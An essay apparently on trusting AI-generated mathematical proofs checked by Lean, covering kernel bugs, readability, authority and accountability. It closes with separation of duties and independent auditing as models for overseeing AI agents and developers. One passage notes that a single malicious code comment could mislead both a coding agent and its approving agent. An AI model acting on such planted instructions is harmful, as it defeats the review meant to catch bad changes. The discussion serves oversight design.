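For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is $8-12+6=2$. For a cube with a smaller cubic cavity sealed inside, it is $16-24+12=4$. Euler had not considered such solids, and mathematicians spent another century finding a definition that excluded them. A proof-checking kernel could not have found that definition for them, because the difficulty was deciding what the theorem should be about.

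Their second point is that trusting a proof means trusting the kernel that checked it, and then the compiler that built the kernel. They overstate this. They write that a reader must also trust the model that produced the proof, but the kernel makes that unnecessary. They also blame shared blind spots for nanoda's acceptance of the false Collatz proof, although nanoda's bug was unrelated to the one in Lean's kernel. Their worry about shared libraries is more serious, because one false lemma in a library would make every statement provable.

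They also question how useful a proof is if nobody can read it. Mathematicians can learn from it that a theorem is true, but a student can't learn a technique from it or apply its ideas elsewhere.

DeMillo and Lipton propose testing an AI company by having it submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts almost any reasonable abstract, and send somebody to explain it and answer questions. A company that kept presenting broken proofs would damage its reputation. DeMillo and Lipton object to companies' reported use of hand-picked referees who know where a result came from and what verdict to expect. First Proof's blind grading avoids much of this problem.

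The main reply is that when a kernel checks the proof, people can concentrate on whether the statement is right and why it is true. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, agrees that acceptance is social but argues that refereeing never checked correctness reliably. After years of work on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, the referees were reportedly 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computations. A formal proof later settled the matter.

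Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper on whether a three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for the subtle mistake that such papers nearly always contain, and suggested formalising the argument in Lean. Fukui did so with AI coding agents and found that an essential step had no proof. He spent months on the check and the reviewer spent very little time, the opposite of what DeMillo and Lipton fear.

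But somebody still has to read the formal statements. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that software can't take over this task completely. A program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, so someone would first have to translate the original question into formal terms, and that translation would need checking too. Eventually a person has to judge what the symbols mean. AI could also produce more statements than people have time to read.

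The replies are convincing about correctness, but DeMillo and Lipton have the better case about understanding. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was certified within a day of its release, yet Fukui concedes that mathematicians still have not absorbed the argument. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) hopes to attract people to the work of checking, repairing and explaining AI-generated proofs with a website that credits them for it. Trombetti has already submitted some proofs without checking every detail, so the site will also show whether credit is enough to find readers for them.

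### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

On Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has checked but, following Descartes, claims to know only what he has studied and convinced himself of. He draws on an account of proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when the argument leaves no choice. Lean automates the sceptic's role. Someone who only hears that Lean accepted a proof has taken no part in the dialogue and is trusting those who report the result.

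This seems right, but it applies to most of what mathematicians believe. Fukui recalls that Vladimir Voevodsky found errors in his own work years after publishing it, which had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's technical arguments in detail. Some authorities are also easier to do without than others. Anyone who doubts a Lean result, including a rival looking for mistakes, can run the kernel if they have access to a large enough computer, but no outsider can check Whitehouse's "valid" this way.

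### Who answers for the result?

Suppose an AI system writes a program that calculates adult doses of zelpradine, the invented blood pressure drug, and a verifier that never makes mistakes confirms that the program meets its specification. A hospital then uses the program for children, and a child is harmed. The program and the verdict were both correct, but someone decided to use the program outside its specification. That person or the hospital has to explain the decision, compensate the family and change the procedure, none of which the verifier can do.

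Accountability therefore requires a person or organisation that could have refused and has something to lose. Friedman notes that OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its October papers, which is very unusual in mathematics. The company can still answer for them, but a reader with a question about one step does not know whom to ask. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose recording which people validated which parts of an AI system's reasoning. This would help identify who is responsible if those people had enough time to check, but otherwise it would only show whom to blame.

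Businesses have long used *separation of duties* to stop one person from controlling a whole transaction. The employee who requests a payment cannot approve it, and a third person compares the accounts with the bank statement. Fraud then requires several people to cooperate. A company can apply the same rule to coding agents by barring the agent that writes a change from approving or deploying it. This offers less protection if both agents take instructions from the same person, or if one malicious comment in the code can mislead both.

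Auditor independence applies the same idea to whole companies. Outside accountants examine a company's books, but the company usually pays them. Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron, and in 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting and other work. It approved accounts that concealed large debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year. Andersen had plenty of expertise and, as it turned out, its whole business at stake. But objecting could have lost it a valuable client immediately, while the penalty for approving bad accounts was distant and uncertain.

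In 2002 the United States barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, but the companies still pay for their audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a more thorough change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show which mattered most.

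A similar scheme for AI would have a public body assign evaluators to developers, pay them from a common levy, and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. Developers would have to give any assigned team the same access they now give to evaluators they choose themselves. The hardest part may be finding enough competent teams that don't already depend on the developers for work.
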